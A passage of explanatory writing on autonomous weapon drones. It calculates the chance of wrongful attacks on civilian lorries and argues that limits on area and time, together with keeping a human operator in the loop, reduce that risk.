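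Limits set beforehand can do more than they might seem to, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a drone searches for military lorries and has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking any civilian lorry for one. If it encounters m civilian lorries and no real target, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian is:

1 − 0.995ᵐ

If ten new lorries per square kilometre appeared each hour, a drone searching 20 square kilometres for three hours would encounter 600, and the chance of a wrongful attack would be 95 per cent. If the commander limited the search to 2 square kilometres and 15 minutes, the drone would encounter five, and the chance would fall to 2.5 per cent. Restricting the drone to a more distinctive target, such as a missile launcher, could reduce the risk further.

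But a limit is only as reliable as the information used to set it. A commander who wrongly believes that an area contains no civilians will set the wrong boundary, and a school could fall inside it if an old map shows the school as a naval building. The drone's mistakes are also not independent, since one unusual type of lorry might fool it every time.

The three rules work better together than alone. A warship can restrict automatic fire to fast objects approaching from one direction, for ten minutes, while a sailor watches and can stop it. A drone can be limited to a set area and time and still need approval for each attack, so that it returns if the link fails. For attacks on people or on buildings that may contain them, keeping an operator in the loop, as Galdorisi and Volner insist, remains the safest of the three defaults. It means missing some targets, and it requires commanders to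 slow down when their staff cannot check targets as fast as the software produces them.
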